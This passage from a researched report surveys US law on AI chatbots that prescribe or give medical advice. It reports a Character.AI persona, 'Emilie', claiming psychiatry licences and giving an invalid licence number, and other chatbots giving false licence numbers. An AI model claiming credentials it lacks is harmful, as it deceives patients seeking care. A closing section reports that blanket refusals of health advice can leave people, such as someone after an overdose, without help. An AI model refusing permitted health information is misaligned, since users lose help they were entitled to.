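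In Nolla's case, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, likewise asks whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe. Utah's answer seems to be that a human does prescribe. The state says a doctor approves each renewal, either directly or through a protocol that doctors set for the software. That fits the federal requirement better than calling the software a prescriber, but it means a doctor may be responsible for thousands of prescriptions they never saw.

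Early in 2026 the FDA declined to comment, saying the issue was outside its remit. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). It also said it had not authorised any AI chatbots but wanted to encourage innovation. The FDA's position allows the trials to continue, but gives the companies no legal protection if the agency changes its mind.

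### Licensing AI systems like doctors

Bressman and his colleagues have proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. Device regulation works well for a program with a narrow task, such as reading a scan, because the regulator can measure how accurately the program does it. A generative model can interpret laboratory results, choose a dose and advise a patient in the same conversation, which makes it more like a clinician.

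A licence would combine an entry test with continuing supervision. Bressman thinks regulators would no longer learn much from an exam like the ones doctors take, because models can excel at such questions and still fail with real patients. He wants tests for the systems' particular faults, such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily with the user, and giving different answers to similar cases.

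Bressman also wants a central authority to set common standards. American medical training varied widely until a 1910 report exposed the differences between schools and led to reforms. He sees Utah's approach as a return to the period before those reforms, with companies proposing their own benchmarks and promising to study the results later. Utah replies that regulators must approve the benchmarks, with advice from clinicians, and that it publishes them in the agreements.

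Licensing would bring its own difficulties. A company can replace a model overnight, so the law would have to say which updates require a new test. Suspending a widely used model could interrupt care for a whole state rather than for one doctor's patients, so regulators might hesitate to do it. Boards run by doctors would also be deciding whether to admit a competitor. The AMA has a more fundamental objection. It holds that AI should support physicians and not replace them, which rules out a licence to practise alone.

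### Other states and Congress

Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Next Web traces the template for these bills to the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale. Separate state licences would not provide the common standard that Bressman wants or settle the FDA question.

Other states are following Utah's approach. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI companies, and Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the states with sandboxes. Some states have instead restricted the use of AI in health care. Utah widened its own scheme in March 2026, and no one voted against the bill on final passage. According to the Better Utah Institute, the state can now also sign "joint interpretation agreements", which settle how existing law applies to a product without waiving it.

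A bill in Congress would amend the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act so that AI systems could prescribe with a state's approval. It was still in committee in April 2026, and Bressman takes its existence as a sign that current law may not allow AI prescribing. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, proposed in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. It could extend Utah's method to the federal rules that Utah cannot waive, but a ten-year waiver would give regulators far fewer occasions to reconsider than Utah's 12-month terms.

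## Chatbots that give treatment advice without prescribing

The companies in Utah's trials needed a waiver because their software issues prescriptions. ChatGPT and most other chatbots don't prescribe or ship drugs, but they will tell users whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. In 2026, regulators and people who say a chatbot harmed them went to court over which existing laws apply to such advice, but the courts have settled very little so far.

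### What the makers offer

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot where users can connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It said the product was meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. The same month, Anthropic began letting some American subscribers connect their health records to its chatbot, Claude.

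Users don't necessarily respect these limits, and chatbots now rarely remind users of them. A woman who uploads her kidney results and asks whether her diabetes tablets are still safe wants treatment advice, whatever the terms of use say. Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon report in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* that the share of AI responses with a medical disclaimer fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

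Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen, also writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, cite a 2026 survey in which 39% of psychologists reported that patients were using AI to diagnose themselves, and about a third reported that patients used it to help with treatment or as an additional therapist. These figures are shares of psychologists, so they don't measure how many patients use AI in these ways.

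### Pennsylvania against Character.AI

Character.AI is mainly an entertainment service where users create characters with set personalities for other users to talk to. By 2026 it had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters, some of which posed as doctors.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose "Emilie", a character with about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked if it could judge whether medication would help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed a British medical degree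 and licences in Britain and Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid licence number, on which the state based its case.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids practising medicine without a licence and claiming to be a licensed practitioner. The board sued over the claim to be licensed, which is far easier to prove and required only a transcript and a licence register. The act also lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. By contrast, the Texas board that fought Teladoc had to defend its own rule with evidence about the quality of care.

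The company argued that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer telling users to treat what a character says as fiction. ConfiMed won in Kansas partly because of its disclaimer, but the rest of its site was accurate, whereas Emilie claimed a licence it did not have. A user who asks directly whether he is talking to a licensed doctor and is given a licence number has some reason to think the answer is not part of the fiction.

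The point about users is harder to dismiss. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer quoted in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), thinks the case raises the question of how closely a developer must police what people do with its product. Athni (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that the state sued only the company and not whoever created Emilie. That seems reasonable because, although the user chose Emilie's profession, the company's model presumably made up the licence number, and only the company can change how the model answers such questions everywhere.

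*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a month after the suit, characters on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, still gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers to reporters at the news organisation Spotlight PA. The reporters had to create some of the doctor characters themselves, so they tested what the software would do if asked rather than what a typical user would meet. Pennsylvania has a 12-member task force to look for such cases, and the Shapiro Administration has set up a form and a hotline for the public to report chatbots.

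### A defendant in bankruptcy

The state had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the impersonation while the case continued. By early December no ruling was public, and the defendant was about to sell its business.

Character Technologies, which ran the service, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the lawsuits were probably not its only serious problem.

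Two days after the filing, a large group of state attorneys general gave the bankruptcy court their conditions for any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that these included removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or lawyers. The attorneys general had negotiated with the company over such terms before it went bankrupt, but had not reached an agreement. They also warned that a buyer could undo the safety measures the company had adopted voluntarily.

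The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for Character.ai's website, apps and models. The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete it around the end of the month (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows.

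Bankruptcy does not generally stop a state from enforcing its licensing laws, and the new owner will have to obey Pennsylvania's. But the board may have to start again with a new defendant. Although Character Technologies is selling its business openly and under a judge's supervision, the sale could affect a slow lawsuit in much the same way as when an online pharmacy reopened under another name.

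The sale also includes records of what people told the chatbots, which the states say contain disclosures about users' mental health. Forty-two attorneys general have objected to an unrestricted transfer. The company says it will not give the buyer the accounts of users under 18. That protects only the children it has identified, and the states believe that poor age checks led it to record many minors as adults. Federal medical privacy law would apply to such records at a hospital, but it generally doesn't cover consumer chatbots.

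### Laws about titles and laws about therapy

Several states have passed laws specifically about AI. Most cover either what a chatbot may call itself or whether it may provide therapy.

| State | Limit |
|---|---|
| California (AB 489) | AI may not use letters such as MD or RN, or an interface that falsely implies a licensed clinician |
| Oregon (HB 2748) | AI may not use nursing titles |
| Tennessee (SB 1580) | AI may not present itself as a licensed mental health professional |
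| Texas | Requires disclosure when AI takes part in diagnosis or treatment |
| Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont | Ban AI therapy chatbots |

The first four rows come from Athni's survey, and the last from Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*.

Laws about titles, such as California's AB 489, do little about bad advice. Suppose a chatbot tells a man in California that he can double his antidepressant. Its maker has broken AB 489 if the chatbot introduced itself as a psychiatrist, but not if it introduced itself as an AI, although the harm to him may be the same. Such laws are easy to obey and fairly easy to enforce, because anyone can check what the chatbot called itself.

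Doctronic promotes itself as an AI doctor while stating that it is unlicensed and gives no medical advice. Whether "AI doctor" falsely implies a licence is debatable, since "AI" indicates that the doctor is a machine.

The therapy bans regulate what the software does, so they are harder to apply. Amir and his co-authors explain that in mental health, talking is itself a treatment. A human therapist's work also has outward signs, such as an appointment, a fee or an office, whereas a chatbot helps with homework and discusses a divorce in the same window, for the same flat subscription. If it suggests that a sleepless man write down his worries and test whether they are realistic, it is giving him a standard exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, but a magazine might suggest the same one. A state will therefore struggle to define when a general chatbot is providing therapy, although it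 can easily ban a product sold as a therapist.

A bill before Congress, the CHATBOT Act, would prohibit AI systems nationwide from impersonating licensed professionals. The White House, by contrast, directed the Justice Department in late 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers too restrictive. The task force would have to win in court, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

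### Why the FDA treats doctors and patients differently

With some exceptions, federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. One exception covers general wellness software, which encourages a healthy lifestyle without referring to a disease. Advice to eat less salt might qualify, but advice to stop a blood pressure drug would not.

In 2016, Congress created another exception for some software that supports clinical decisions. The software must make its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. For example, a program might read an elderly woman's kidney results and recommend a lower dose of her blood thinner. The exception may apply if her doctor uses the program and can see which results and which guideline led to the recommendation,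 but it does not apply if her daughter uses the program at home, even though the recommendation is the same.

The distinction assumes that the doctor, unlike the daughter, will catch a mistake. Busy doctors may accept a recommendation without checking it, and some patients with a long illness know its drugs very well. But the doctor has the training to disagree and answers to a licensing board if she doesn't use it.

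The FDA revised its guidance on both exceptions in January 2026. It relaxed its policy on software for clinicians, and no longer plans to object if a program offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. It did not extend the exception to advice for patients.

A chatbot that gives individual advice about drugs therefore seems to be a device. Its makers can answer that they do not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, and the legal definition depends on intent. Even when a product carries a disclaimer, the FDA can consider how the company designs and advertises it, but the agency has not said clearly how it would judge a general chatbot. When Payne asked in May whether AI doctor chatbots fall under its rules, the agency declined to comment.

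Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Payne that this silence gives companies "carte blanche". He also thinks a product can be both a device, which the FDA regulates, and the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. By then the FDA had authorised 1,430 devices that use AI, although an official had said in the autumn of 2025 that none authorised so far was for a mental health condition.

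The agency has a practical reason to hesitate. If it treated ChatGPT as a device because people ask it about their medicines, it might have to review a product that answers questions on every subject and changes every few months. Amir and his co-authors report that the agency has shown interest in reviewing generative AI through a process that resembles licensing. Such a process would suit dedicated medical products better than general chatbots, whose makers deny any medical purpose.

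### When advice is free speech

The First Amendment may limit what any of these regulators can do. A state can forbid an unlicensed person to perform surgery because surgery is conduct, but a chatbot produces only words. On 31 March 2026, the US Supreme Court made it harder for states to regulate treatment that consists of words.

Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy, which aims to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. She treated clients only by talking to them. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that two lower courts upheld the ban because they regarded it as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, with Justice Neil Gorsuch writing the opinion and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissenting, according to the Free Speech Center's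 *Chiles v. Salazar*.

The court held that, as applied to Chiles, the law restricted speech based on its viewpoint. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, and few laws do. The state has to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will make it harder for states to defend other laws on medical practice.

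Gorsuch said that the decision applied to laws banning treatments that consist only of speech. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* doubts that this limit will contain the damage to professional standards. The limit is real for most of medicine, since doctors also prescribe, inject and operate. It is much less help to a state that wants to regulate chatbots, because everything they do consists of speech.

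How much the ruling helps a chatbot's maker probably depends on which law is being challenged. Bans on false credentials look most likely to survive, because they apply to a false statement of fact, whatever opinions the chatbot expresses. Character.AI might still argue that Emilie is no more an impostor than an actor who plays a doctor. The therapy bans are more vulnerable because they forbid treatment by conversation. It helps their defence that they forbid all AI therapy, whereas Colorado's law favoured one view of a subject over another.

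Unlike advice, a prescription authorises a pharmacist to dispense a drug. An assistant that only advises therefore has a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that prescribes, even though fewer people can catch its mistakes.

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it did at that stage of a case against Character Technologies, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. If other courts agree with her on users' rights, the companies may get most of the protection they want without a ruling on whether chatbot output is speech.

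### Suing over bad advice

A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice, but malpractice standards apply to professionals, and a chatbot isn't one. People who blame a chatbot for an injury have mostly turned to product liability law, which can hold a maker responsible for a defective product even if the maker was not careless.

In the leading case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred all her claims. Judge Conway let most of the claims go ahead. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), she held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

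Etkin and Joralemon think the ruling suggests that courts may judge AI advice under the rules for defective drugs and devices, which goes somewhat further than the judge did. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to take twice the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and she damages her liver. If she sues because the advice was wrong, the company will reply that the advice is expression rather than a product defect. She would do better to argue that the company should have made the chatbot check every dose against the drug's official label, since a missing safety feature looks more like the defects the judge had in mind.

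Garcia and several other families settled, so her case ended without a verdict, and the court file closed in October 2026. The trial judge's order does not bind other courts, and by late October no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

Newer suits deal with medical advice more directly. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until a large blood clot reached his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He will have to show that he would have sought care in time without that advice. Another plaintiff says that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). If that argument succeeds, private citizens could bring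 the harder kind of case that Pennsylvania's board avoided.

States are suing OpenAI too, under consumer protection laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and at least six other states sued on a single day in October. As with the online pharmacies, a state that wins may protect only its own residents.

### Good answers, poor decisions

Courts will want to know whether the advice is any good. In the best-known trial with ordinary users, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

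| | Chatbot alone | People using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used chatbots did no better than those who didn't. Much of the chatbots' knowledge went unused because users left out important symptoms, or received several suggestions and picked the wrong one.

The models in the trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. A better model may ask for the missing symptoms, and the gap may have narrowed considerably. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The trial's method should still be useful for newer models, because a company that tests its chatbot only on complete, well-written cases learns little about how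 it responds when a frightened person types half a sentence.

ChatGPT Health, a newer product, sometimes gave poor triage advice even when the cases were well written. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. It told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to be less urgent when family or friends were described as playing down the symptoms.

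That test used the early 2026 version of the product, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the result does not establish that the chatbot fails half of people having an emergency. It does show that a company can release a health product with serious gaps and that outsiders may be the ones to report them.

There is little evidence about drugs in particular. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 study in which chatbots gave mostly good answers about substance use and recovery, but occasionally dangerous ones. Poison control centres and emergency departments have seen patients who acted on a chatbot's advice about mixing drugs. They don't see people who avoided a dangerous mixture because of a chatbot's advice, so we cannot tell from their reports whether the advice does more harm than good.

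### What a refusal costs

The simplest way for a company to avoid all these risks is to refuse to give treatment advice. Some of the people it turned away would lose little, because they could call a doctor in the morning. Others use a chatbot because they have no doctor or because the surgery is closed. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours, and that people in underserved rural areas of the United States sent nearly 600,000 health care messages a week. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show what users would have done without ChatGPT.

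Shame also keeps people from doctors. Etkin and Joralemon describe people who ask chatbots about illegal drugs because they feel unable to ask a clinician, and argue that a blanket refusal drives them to worse sources. They point out that a doctor may not prescribe heroin but may tell a patient how to lower the risk of an overdose, and that professional guidelines recommend doing so. They want chatbots to follow the same principle by explaining how to test a drug for fentanyl, refusing to explain how to make methamphetamine, and referring people to addiction services.

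Their rule works well for those examples but less well when someone asks how much of a drug is too much, because a worried mother and a suicidal teenager might phrase that question in the same way. A doctor would notice who was asking, whereas a chatbot can ask why the person wants to know but has to rely on the answer.

Etkin and Joralemon also don't measure how many people a refusal would harm, and the states that banned therapy chatbots didn't have that figure either. The harm surely varies with the question. Someone who asks for a diet plan and is refused loses very little. But someone who has taken too many paracetamol tablets at night may feel well, and if the chatbot says only that it cannot give medical advice, they may go to bed instead of going to hospital.
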